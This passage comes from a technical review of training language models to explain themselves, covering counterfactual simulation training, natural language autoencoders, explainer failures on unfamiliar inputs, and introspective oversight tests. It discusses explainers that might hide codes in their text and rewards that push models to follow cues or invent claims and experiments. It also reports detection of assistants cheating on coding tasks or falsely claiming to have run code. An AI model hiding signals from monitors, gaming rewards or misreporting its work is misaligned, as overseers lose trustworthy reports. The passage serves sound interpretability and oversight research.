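Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training is the closest equivalent of REAL-X for explanations in words. The explainer is a language model that writes its reasoning before its answer. The reader is a second language model, the simulator, which stays fixed during training.

In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model answers "no", but without the user's opinion it answers "yes". The simulator receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts how the model would answer without the opinion. The model's reasoning doesn't mention the opinion before training. After training, it gives arguments for "yes" and then a statement that the model will change its answer to agree with the user, so the simulator can predict the "yes".

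When the simulator predicts wrongly, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence explicitly, with up to ten attempts. Training then raises the probability of helpful reasoning $r^+$ and lowers that of unhelpful reasoning $r^-$. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the loss for a question $x$ is

$$-R\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)-0.4\,R\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)\bigr)$$

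Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that go with each piece of reasoning. The weight $R$ rises to 5 when showing the simulator the reasoning, and not just the answer, changes whether it is right.

The main results are for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the simulator caught 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A combined measure, the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it caught and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly passed, rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets.

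The simulator that sees only the answer provides a check on these gains. Its score stayed flat in the cue experiments, so the improvement came from the reasoning. But when another language model wrote more general follow-up questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the simulator improved just as much without seeing the reasoning. The model's answers had become easier to predict, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

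The weighting creates another way to score well. The simulator usually needs the reasoning only when a cue has changed the answer, so the extra reward mostly goes to cases where the model followed the cue and reported it. This encourages the model to follow cues as well as report them. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 to keep the rate of influence roughly constant, and warn that a higher weight can increase that rate.

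They also tried putting the cue only in the follow-up question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model couldn't know which of six cues would appear, and it learned to guess one and discuss it. Through the reward, it had learned to produce text that would sometimes help the simulator, whether or not the text was about anything in the prompt.

Because the simulator doesn't learn, it and the explainer can't develop a private code together. The explainer could still learn phrases that shift this simulator's output, much as Hsia's procedure exploits a fixed evaluator. The main experiments don't test for this, for example by paraphrasing the reasoning before the simulator reads it. The published examples are in ordinary English that a person can follow, so hidden signalling is only a possibility here.

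### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are closer to L2X, because the explainer and the reader learn together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use them to describe a model's internal state at one point in a text, rather than what influenced its answer. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Both start as copies of the target model, and training minimizes

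$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h-\text{AR}(z)\bigr\|^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require $z$ to be true or even readable. A description also has far more room for a code than the choice of a pixel does. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, a 500-token description can carry about 8,300 bits.

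The main safeguard is how training begins. Claude Opus 4.5 first writes summaries of text snippets, focusing on what a model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries and the reconstructor learns to read them, which gives a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to 0.6 to 0.8, with a penalty that discourages the text from drifting too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. This is the clearest example in text of the failure L2X showed with pixels.

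To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, but shortening also removes real content. These tests make it unlikely that the descriptions contain a code based on exact wording or order.

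Editing the meaning of a description also had predictable effects. One description showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly in roughly half of the attempts, so the words must carry at least some of their ordinary meaning.

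Invented content is a more serious problem. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on the right topic still helped more than unrelated ones. The name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor, so the objective can reward a false statement.

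A follow-up on the Alignment Forum, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), pushed this further using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Its researchers trained one autoencoder on Claude's ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had written to be false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions fitted the text:

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after training |
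|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Training on reconstruction also reduced the share of the ordinary autoencoder's claims that were plausible, which was 21% at the start. The much larger Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but its claims were more reliable, at 64% for general themes and 24% for specific details.

These results show that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that the claims are true. They don't prove that the false claims contain a code. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the closing paragraph about that word reached 0.67. A few correct details may therefore account for most of the score. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. A paraphrase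 test wouldn't detect that, because a paraphrase keeps the false claims.

### Explainers trained on fixed labels

When an attribution network is trained to fit precomputed scores, no second network reads its output, so the two can't develop a private code. FastSHAP does use a second network, but that network is already trained, and each set of scores has to fit its outputs for many random subsets of the input features. Other amortized designs are less safe. Jethani and colleagues warn about explainers that output a small linear model for each input and are rewarded when that model predicts the label. Such an explainer could put the answer in the constant term and set every feature's weight to zero.

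In the hint experiments of Li and colleagues, as with fitted attributions, the explainer gains nothing from unusual wording. It can still guess from surface patterns, such as whether the hint disagrees with the model's likely answer. Most of those guesses would be correct for Qwen3-8B, but the explainer could make them without detecting any influence inside the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs of guessing in a related design that trained models on known answers to questions about activations. Rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one model confidently invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The researchers point out that the explainer can build a plausible answer around the question, and the same is true of any counterfactual question that names the cue.

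## What happens to an attribution network on unfamiliar inputs?

The guarantees for attribution networks cover only the kind of inputs used in training. But someone may train a network on restaurant reviews and use it on film reviews, or train it on one hospital's patients and use it on another's. The training objective shows why the network's scores may then be wrong, but researchers have rarely measured how large the errors are.

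### What training leaves open

Let $\hat a_\theta(x)$ be the explainer's output for an input $x$, $a(x)$ the correct attribution, and $p(x)$ the probability of $x$ in the training data. Leaving label noise aside, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_p(\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl\|\hat a_\theta(x)-a(x)\bigr\|^2$$

The training loss weights the error on each input by how often that input occurs, so errors on inputs with $p(x)=0$ don't count. For example, two explainers trained only on restaurant reviews could give identical scores on all of them but differ on a film review containing "gripping". One could score the word highly because it resembles other words of praise, while the other gives it zero. Their training losses are equal, so which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and optimizer. The same is true of FastSHAP, whose loss is also an average over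 training inputs.

Suppose the inputs in use follow a different distribution $q$. If no input is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, then

$$\mathcal{L}_q(\theta)\le C\,\mathcal{L}_p(\theta)$$

With a training error of 0.001 and $C=50$, the error in use could reach 0.05. If some inputs never occur in training, no finite $C$ exists and the training loss puts no limit on the error.

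Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a target model can also change while its inputs stay the same:

| Situation | Example for a restaurant review explainer | What a low training loss implies |
|---|---|---|
| New input of the same kind | An unseen restaurant review | A low average error, unless the network has memorized its training data |
| New domain | A film review | Nothing about texts unlike any restaurant review |
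| Rare cause | A review that turns on the word "salmonella" | Little, because such reviews barely affect the average |
| Changed target model | The same reviews, but a retrained classifier | Nothing about the new classifier |

Suppose the rare cause is the word "salmonella", which occurs in one review in 1,000. Its correct score is −0.5, but the explainer gives it zero. This adds $0.25/1000=0.00025$ to the average squared error. An error of only 0.02 on a word that occurs in every review adds 0.0004, so correcting the common word reduces the average more. A training set of 5,000 reviews would contain "salmonella" about five times. The explainer might still score "salmonella" correctly if its pretrained language model already represents the word as similar to "poisoning".

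Changing the target model causes a different problem, because an explainer that receives only the text gives the same scores before and after someone retrains the classifier. If its scores matched the old classifier's attributions perfectly, its squared error for the new one equals $\|a_{\text{new}}(x)-a_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2$. Alkhatib and Boström's explainer also receives the target's prediction, so it could respond to a changed prediction, but not to a change in how the classifier reaches the same prediction.

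In a new domain, the correct attributions can change a lot while the target's predictions look normal. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann et al., 2023) gives an example with a model that adds two numbers. In the training data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sums have the same distribution, so someone who monitors only the predictions sees no change.

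For this model, the Shapley value of each number is the number minus its training average. The averages are 0.5 for the first number and 1.5 for the second. In training, the Shapley values always lie between −0.5 and +0.5, but for a typical new input of 1.5 and 0.5, they are +1 and −1. An explainer that gives both numbers a score of zero is badly wrong, yet its scores add up to the correct total, so FastSHAP's adjustment, which enforces that total, would leave them unchanged.

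### The direct tests

Explainers seem to work well on new inputs of the same kind as their training data. With equal computation, Covert and colleagues' image explainer still clearly outperformed KernelSHAP on unseen photographs for most training set sizes. They also trained a network to predict how much each image in a dataset contributes to a classifier's accuracy. Its error was only slightly higher on unseen images than on its training images.

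For text, Yang and colleagues ran one test in a new domain. They trained a classifier and its explainer on restaurant reviews, then used both on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with the reference was about 0.50, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 samples. The explainer took 0.017 seconds per text and KernelSHAP took 1.6 seconds.

The correlation fell from 0.61 on restaurant reviews to 0.50 on SST-2, but Shapley values are easier to estimate on SST-2 because its texts are much shorter. KernelSHAP reached 0.46 there with 100 samples, but only 0.24 on restaurant reviews with 200. An explainer trained on SST-2 might therefore have scored well above 0.61. Yang and colleagues didn't train one, so we don't know how much the change of domain lowered the correlation.

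In their conclusions, they suggest that one explainer may serve several domains, but they also advise against explaining predictions in a new domain without verification, because the explanations may be unreliable.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used attribution scores to help adapt their MNLI classifier to MRPC, a dataset about whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy was 68.0% with the explainer's scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's, and 67.3% with the same score for every word. The attributions hardly mattered, so this experiment adds little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

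The most extensive test uses images. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer on ImageNet photographs and applied it to ten other datasets, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. Their reference for each dataset was KernelSHAP, run with 500 samples on a classifier fine-tuned on that dataset.

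Their main method builds the explainer into the classifier. They train one ImageNet model with explanation labels and one without, subtract the second model's weights from the first's, and add most of the difference to a classifier for the new dataset. The table gives averages over the ten datasets. The rank correlation is Kendall's, the share of patch pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

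| Source of the attributions | Rank correlation | Same top patch as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no explanation training | −0.095 | 1.2% |
| Separate explainer trained on ImageNet | 0.177 | 9.7% |
| ImageNet weight difference added to the new classifier | 0.200 | 13.3% |
| Model trained on the new dataset's explanation labels | 0.242 | 24.8% |

With 49 patches per image, a random guess would match the top patch about 2% of the time. The separate explainer therefore carries over to some extent, but it finds the top patch much less often than models trained on the new data. Part of this gap may arise because the models in the last row also learn to classify the images, and because the classifier being explained changes along with the dataset.

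The reference is also noisy, which limits every score in the table. The ten most important patches from a second KernelSHAP run had an overlap of 0.211 with the reference's top ten (shared patches divided by all patches on either list). The separate explainer scored higher, at 0.247, probably because training averaged out some of the noise in its labels.

Results varied widely between datasets. The separate explainer matched the top patch for 24.1% of traffic signs but only 3.2% of satellite images, barely above chance. Yoshikawa and colleagues also masked patches in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence. The explainer's ranking beat a random one in 38 of 40 comparisons, and both exceptions were on satellite images.

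A control experiment suggests what an explainer may output when it can't rely on an image's content. Yoshikawa and colleagues shuffled the explanation labels so that each ImageNet photograph got another photograph's label, then repeated their main method. With shuffled labels, the best an explainer can do is predict the average attribution map for every image. That average probably favours the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put their subject.

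On a slightly different set of ten datasets, the rank correlation was 0.190 with shuffled labels and 0.204 with the correct ones. The top patch matched 7.9% of the time with shuffled labels and 13.2% with the correct ones. A typical pattern therefore accounts for most of the rank correlation, while finding the most important patch depends more on the image. The exact figures are uncertain because the control used a single shuffle.

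*TVE*, an explainer pretrained on ImageNet for reuse across tasks, shows a similar pattern. The *TVE* paper (2023) describes the network it builds on as adaptable within the scope of its pretraining data. In Yoshikawa and colleagues' tests, the explainer beat a random ranking in 37 of 40 comparisons, and all three failures were on images of digits.

*ExplainerPFN* trains only on synthetic tabular datasets, so every real dataset is a new domain for it. It performs about as well as explainers that receive 2 to 10 SHAP explanations from the real dataset. At least for small tables, a few explanations from the right domain can therefore help as much as extensive training on other domains.

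None of these tests compares two explainers for the same target model that differ only in whether they were trained on the new domain. That comparison would isolate how much distribution shift degrades the explanations. There is even less evidence on rare causes. Yang and colleagues suggest that their network misses rare words, but they didn't measure accuracy by word frequency.

### Amortized Bayesian inference

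Statisticians have studied the same problem more thoroughly. In Bayesian inference, a researcher has a model of how unknown parameters $\theta$ produce data $x$, and wants the posterior $p(\theta\mid x)$, which gives the probability of each parameter value given the data. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), runs a long computation for every dataset. Amortized inference instead simulates many datasets from known parameters and trains a network to predict the posterior in one pass. The simulated pairs of parameters and datasets correspond to attribution labels.

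An amortized inference network can fail when real data differ from the simulations it was trained on. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a software library for amortized inference, contrasts this with MCMC. If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior that the statistical model implies, even if that model describes reality badly. A network may instead return something that reflects its training data and architecture. KernelSHAP differs from an attribution network in much the same way, because it still runs the target model on the unfamiliar input.

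*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) shows how abruptly a network can fail. Its test has ten parameters, each with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation is one parameter plus noise of variance 1. For an observation of 2, the correct posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5.

After training on 1,024 simulations, the standard network failed completely when all ten observations were near 2. Its posterior variance shrank to almost zero, so it was most confident where it was wrong. About 3% of simulated datasets would lie at least this far from the centre, so such data aren't especially unusual.

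Their remedy uses real data whose true parameters are unknown. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)}$$

The left side doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the right side must be the same for every parameter value. Suppose the numerator is 0.02 for one value and 0.01 for another. The posterior must then be twice as high at the first value. If the network gives both the same height, it is wrong, and nobody needs to know the true parameters to see this. For a real dataset $x^*$ and the network's posterior $q$, the additional loss is

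$$\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\bigl[\log p(x^*\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\log q(\theta\mid x^*)\bigr]$$

Mishra and colleagues tested this on air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. One parameter, $\beta$, describes how strongly one year's change in traffic predicts the next. They compared the network's posterior for $\beta$ with the result from Stan, a standard MCMC program:

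| Real data in the additional loss | Error in the mean of $\beta$ | Distance between posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| 4 countries | 0.012 | 0.070 |
| 8 countries | 0.031 | 0.054 |
| 15 countries | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The prior for $\beta$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the original error of 0.153 is large. Four countries seem to give a better result than eight in the middle column, possibly because errors in opposite directions cancel across countries. The distance between the whole posteriors falls steadily. In the last row, the network has trained on every country in the test, so that row doesn't show how well it handles new countries.

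The additional loss works best when researchers can calculate $p(x\mid\theta)$ exactly, and the posteriors were less accurate when a second network had to estimate it. An attribution network has a similar option, because anyone who can run the target model can create labels for inputs from the new domain. FastSHAP's surrogate could cause the same problem as the second network, because it was also trained on the old domain. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) instead flags suspect datasets so that slower methods can handle them.

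### Five predictions for self-explanation

None of these experiments involved language models explaining themselves, so the following predictions are inferences. The argument from the training objective also applies to language models, because cross-entropy loss is averaged over training prompts too. However, a language model is pretrained on far more text than its explanation training contains, and this may help it on unfamiliar prompts.

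1. **Self-explaining models will learn systematic errors in their labels.** The labels for a duplicated hint, which miss its influence, are one example. This is the safest of the five predictions, because it follows from the objective even without distribution shift.

2. **On unfamiliar prompts, models will tend to give explanations typical of their training data.** About two thirds of the hints in Li and colleagues' experiment changed Qwen3-8B's answer. Suppose a new kind of cue changes only 10% of answers, but the explainer still predicts a change two thirds of the time, regardless of the prompt. It would be right about 37% of the time. The shuffled image labels support this prediction, but the objective alone doesn't imply it. A model could also fall back on habits from before its explanation training, such as denying that hints matter.

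3. **Models will miss rare causes.** If a cause affects one training prompt in 1,000, ignoring it lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A high overall score could easily hide this, so researchers would need to test rare causes separately.

4. **Explanations will lag behind when the target model changes.** Suppose further training changes whether a hint matters in 30% of cases. A perfect explainer of the old model would then be right about the new one only 70% of the time. The lag could be smaller if the explainer and the target share weights, because the same training would change both.

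5. **Another model trained on the same labels will explain the target equally well, unless shared internals help.** The training loss depends only on the prompts, the labels and the explainer's output, so it gives the target no built-in advantage. This is the least certain prediction, because the image experiments hint at a benefit from shared weights. Adding the weight difference to the new classifier worked better than using a separate explainer in 37 of 40 comparisons. Yoshikawa and colleagues also added the same difference to two classifiers that saw identical pictures, each containing a digit and a piece of clothing. The digit classifier placed 57% of its top patches on the digit, and the clothing classifier placed 92% on the clothing, compared with 15% and 22% by chance. The explanations therefore followed what each classifier had learned to look for, although the experiment didn't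 include a separate explainer for comparison.

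## How far does trained self-explanation carry beyond its training data?

Several groups have trained a model to explain itself and then tested it on something missing from its training. Their results are a check on the predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The changes range in size from a new explanation format to kinds of influence that the model never trained on.

### New formats and new subjects

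Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2 on one-word explanations and then allowed longer ones. On tweets, hiding all the words that the 13B model listed as important changed its prediction 43.5% of the time, up from 23.4% before training. Hiding more words makes a change more likely whichever words they are, so the researchers also compared explanations of equal length. In that comparison, the lists of important words were consistently better than before training, but the redacted and rewritten texts were not.

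They also asked for styles of explanation that the model hadn't trained on, keeping the model and the texts the same. For example, a model that had learned to name the word "hate" now had to rewrite the tweet so that its prediction would flip. Doi and colleagues report that scores generally rose. However, the scores cover only answers in the requested format, and some models produced very few of those. The table shows how many of roughly 5,000 answers from the 13B model were usable:

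| Training | Requested explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Redaction | 1,291 | 685 | 2,743 |
| Attribution | Redaction | 175 | 1,382 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Redaction | 617 | 46 | 1 |
| None | Counterfactual | 1,072 | 536 | 1,094 |
| Attribution | Counterfactual | 1,069 | 783 | 622 |
| Redaction | Counterfactual | 96 | 410 | 30 |

After attribution training on headlines, the model produced only one usable redaction, compared with 2,743 before. It probably kept answering with one word, as it had in training. Another score is based on 175 tweets after training and 1,291 before, and the two sets may also differ in difficulty. There is better evidence about transfer from redaction or counterfactual training to attribution, because models trained on those tasks still gave at least 3,293 usable attributions on every task.

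Attribution training carries over only partly to new tasks. Training on tweets raised the 13B model's score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so about half of the benefit carried over. Gains on redactions and counterfactuals didn't carry over reliably.

Admoni and colleagues changed the subject of the questions, for example from common sense to school science, but kept the multiple-choice format and the attribution method. They report that the small gains from preference training generalize robustly across subjects. The gains don't carry over to a second attribution method, however, so the model may mainly have learned to write explanations that suit one method.

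*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also reports transfer to new datasets. The correlation between whether an added phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it reached 0.691 on these datasets, higher than any of the paper's results on the training datasets. However, the possible cause in these tests was still a phrase that the researchers had inserted.

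### From implanted preferences to the model's own

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report preferences that came from fine-tuning. To test whether this also helped the models report preferences they already had, the researchers used 100 new characters, each with a new type of choice, such as choosing a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean. Each choice still had two options and five named attributes. The researchers used 100 choices per character to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute, then asked the models to report those weights.

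| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted preferences, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted preferences, after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models improved at least as much on native preferences as on implanted ones, although they had also trained on twice as many reports (100 characters instead of 50). For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

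The native results are harder to interpret. Unlike the random implanted weights, native weights probably follow common sense, so a model could report them fairly well by describing what a typical buyer wants. Training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. For example, an untrained model might report a high positive weight for price because price matters, when the correct weight is negative because a higher price makes an option less attractive. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test influences other than weights in this kind of choice.

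### Investigating behaviour that nobody planned

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the cause, listed it or found it by removing words. *Would this change your answer?* instead uses a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which an agent edits prompts to find what causes surprising behaviour in real conversations. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

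The investigator model rates how unexpected each behaviour is on a five-point scale. It keeps behaviours rated 3 or higher that occur in at least 30% of responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines each one. The agent then tries to confirm the likely cause and rule out competing ones. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the score must be at least 7 out of 10 for training data and 8 for test data.

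In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

Each training investigation runs the target model roughly 60 to 90 times. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the investigator, each one also costs about $0.90, and the full set of 28,330 for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000. Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so any improvement it shows can't come from copying a stronger model.

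Karvonen and colleagues built two training targets from these investigations. In counterfactual prediction, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a single edit. For open-ended self-explanation, it learns to reproduce a text containing the supported causes, the experiments behind each, the causes the agent ruled out, and a summary.

The random-number function from the earlier example shows how much more an open-ended explanation can contain than a list of separate effects. Renaming both parameters lowered Gemma-3-27B's error rate from 87% to 3%, while renaming only "max" lowered it to 17% and renaming only "min" to 7%. The separate drops of 70 and 80 points add up to far more than the 84-point drop from renaming both. In the explanation, the error depends on the two names appearing together, which accounts for the discrepancy.

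### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested both trained models on hints, which their training had not targeted. In one test, a user describes a personal conflict and gives an opinion on who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question comes with a hint such as a professor's suggested answer. In both, the model has already agreed with the hint and predicts whether it would answer differently if the hint were removed. Half of the 300 hints in each test had changed the model's answer. The prediction questions use the same template as in training, so the tests cover a new kind of influence in a familiar format.

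The table shows the share of correct predictions, with Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts for comparison:

| | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, personal conflicts | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, personal conflicts | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models improved on both tests, but only Qwen3-8B beat Opus, and only on personal conflicts. Accuracy understates what the larger model learned, because that model rarely answered "yes" even when it gave influential cues a higher probability than harmless ones.

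As with Li and colleagues' hints, a model could pass these tests by working out its answer without the cue. On exam questions, a strong model could use an even easier method and check whether the answer was right, because the cues pointed to random options and answers that stayed the same were therefore more likely to be correct. Karvonen and colleagues think this helped Opus.

The evaluation also used new investigations from WildChat, which was also used in training, and from PETRI, a tool in which one model leads another through long, risky scenarios. Models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The improvement on WildChat extended to PETRI, and both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus on every set.

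These test sets exclude claims with vague causes, confounded edits, or effects that the researchers couldn't reproduce. When Karvonen and colleagues included those claims, the trained models moved slightly ahead of Opus on WildChat, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for Qwen3.5-397B. The lead came mainly from claims with vague causes. That makes sense if training teaches a model about the target's habits, which matter most when the transcript contains few clues.

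### Explaining without a candidate cause

Open-ended training carried over much less well. Karvonen and colleagues used the same hint cases but asked the model why it gave its answer, then checked whether its explanation cited the hint. A good explanation should cite the hint if and only if it changed the answer.

| Share of explanations that blamed the cue | Before: cue mattered | Before: cue didn't matter | After: cue mattered | After: cue didn't matter |
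|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, personal conflicts | 1% | 1% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 9% | 1% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, personal conflicts | 0% | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 38% | 3% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never attributed its answers to the cue. After training, it did so equally often whether or not the cue had affected the answer, so its explanations sound more candid but contain no more information about the cue. The larger model learned to distinguish cases where the cue mattered from cases where it didn't. Its overall accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. Nearly all of that gain came from personal conflicts, where accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. On exam questions it rose by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance with 300 cases.

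Five other language models read the explanations for new investigations and predicted the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models did not change the readers' accuracy. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest readers, such as Gemma-3-12B, but made the strongest ones less accurate.

The same explanations can help weaker readers and hurt stronger ones. Suppose an explanation points to the right prediction 65% of the time, and readers always follow it. A reader who would have been right 58% of the time gains 7 percentage points, while one who would have been right 75% of the time loses 10. Strong readers could have avoided the loss by ignoring the explanations, but the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

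Mayne and colleagues had found that a model's explanations help readers even when the model was not trained to explain itself. They compare an explanation to the simple models that LIME and SHAP fit around a single input, since both should predict how the model behaves on similar inputs. But their test cases were short lists of features, whereas a CHIVE transcript is often long and messy, so an explanation may never mention the part that the edit changes.

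In cases with one clear trigger, such as a specific phrase, Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether the explanation mentioned it. All the models with open-ended training improved on this test, but the researchers treat the result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training explanations and the answers used for scoring.

### Why naming the cause is harder

In counterfactual prediction, the model judges a single candidate, and half of the training claims are true. A model that explains itself freely has to choose from everything in the prompt, where most candidates are false.

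Suppose a prompt contains 20 plausible causes and only one is real. A model that flags 80% of real causes and 20% of false ones would flag 0.8 real causes and 3.8 false ones on average, so only about one in six flagged causes would be real. If there were three plausible causes instead of 20, still with only one real, two in three flagged causes would be real.

A short list of possible causes may be realistic. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that other researchers had already traced using natural language autoencoders, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that choosing between hypotheses deserves more attention than generating them. They didn't test whether a model could list a few causes and then use its trained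 predictions to choose between them.

The labels for open-ended explanations are also less reliable. Rerunning the model shows whether an edit changes its behaviour, apart from sampling noise, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They also found that language models couldn't reliably judge the explanations. Explanations often named something close to the tested cause without matching it, and longer answers could score well by including more guesses.

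The format may have made this worse. The explanations include results such as "about 57% of the time" from experiments that the model never sees. A model trained to reproduce these figures may learn to invent plausible experiments and report them with confidence. A one-paragraph format performed about as well as the full report, so the detailed figures can't be the whole problem.

The comparison between the two targets was not fully controlled either. Qwen3-8B was trained once on 36,824 yes-or-no claims but three times on 21,780 explanations. The hint tests also suit yes-or-no prediction better because they use the template from its training.

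Tools for reading a model's internal activations did not help Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits on Gemma-3-27B. Karvonen and colleagues gave it three such tools, including a natural language autoencoder. Its AUROC was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

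### Training on general questions about the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a larger change in the kind of question. The researchers added a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's weights and answers questions about the assistant, the role that talks to users.

The supervised training used two kinds of question. Some asked what the assistant would do next, such as how it would begin its response. Others asked about a response written under a hidden instruction, for example to sound like a disappointed museum educator. None asked how an edit would change an answer. The tests covered five different problems, and the table compares the observer's AUROC with that of a model trained on general examples of honesty and given a prompt that asks for honest answers:

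| Question in the test | Observer | Honesty training and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Would the verdict change without the user's opinion? | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Did the assistant give an answer it didn't believe? | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Is the assistant cheating on a coding task? | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Did it falsely claim to be human or to have run code? | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Would an irrelevant bet shift its numerical estimate? | 0.890 | 0.767 |
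| Average | 0.907 | 0.884 |

Simply asking the untrained assistant gave an average of 0.776, so the observer's training carried over well. But honesty training with the prompt produced about four fifths of the same improvement without any labels about the model's own behaviour. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model reporting more readily what it could already detect. The exception is the bet, where the observer had to predict, for example, whether an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes would fall if a high answer sent money to a bad cause.

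The scores use the probabilities the observer assigns to each answer, which contain more information than its written replies. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a probability, its average score was 0.719. Reinforcement learning on questions that included CHIVE-style edits raised this to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 scored by a much larger model, GLM-5.3, reading the transcript. The experiments cover one target model, and the cheating test has only 40 cases.

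The researchers didn't score the observer's free-form answers. In about 15% of the hidden-instruction examples, the training answer quotes from a different response to the same prompt, which the observer never sees. Training on such answers could teach the observer to invent quotations, and yes-or-no tests wouldn't reveal this.

### Typical explanations and rare causes

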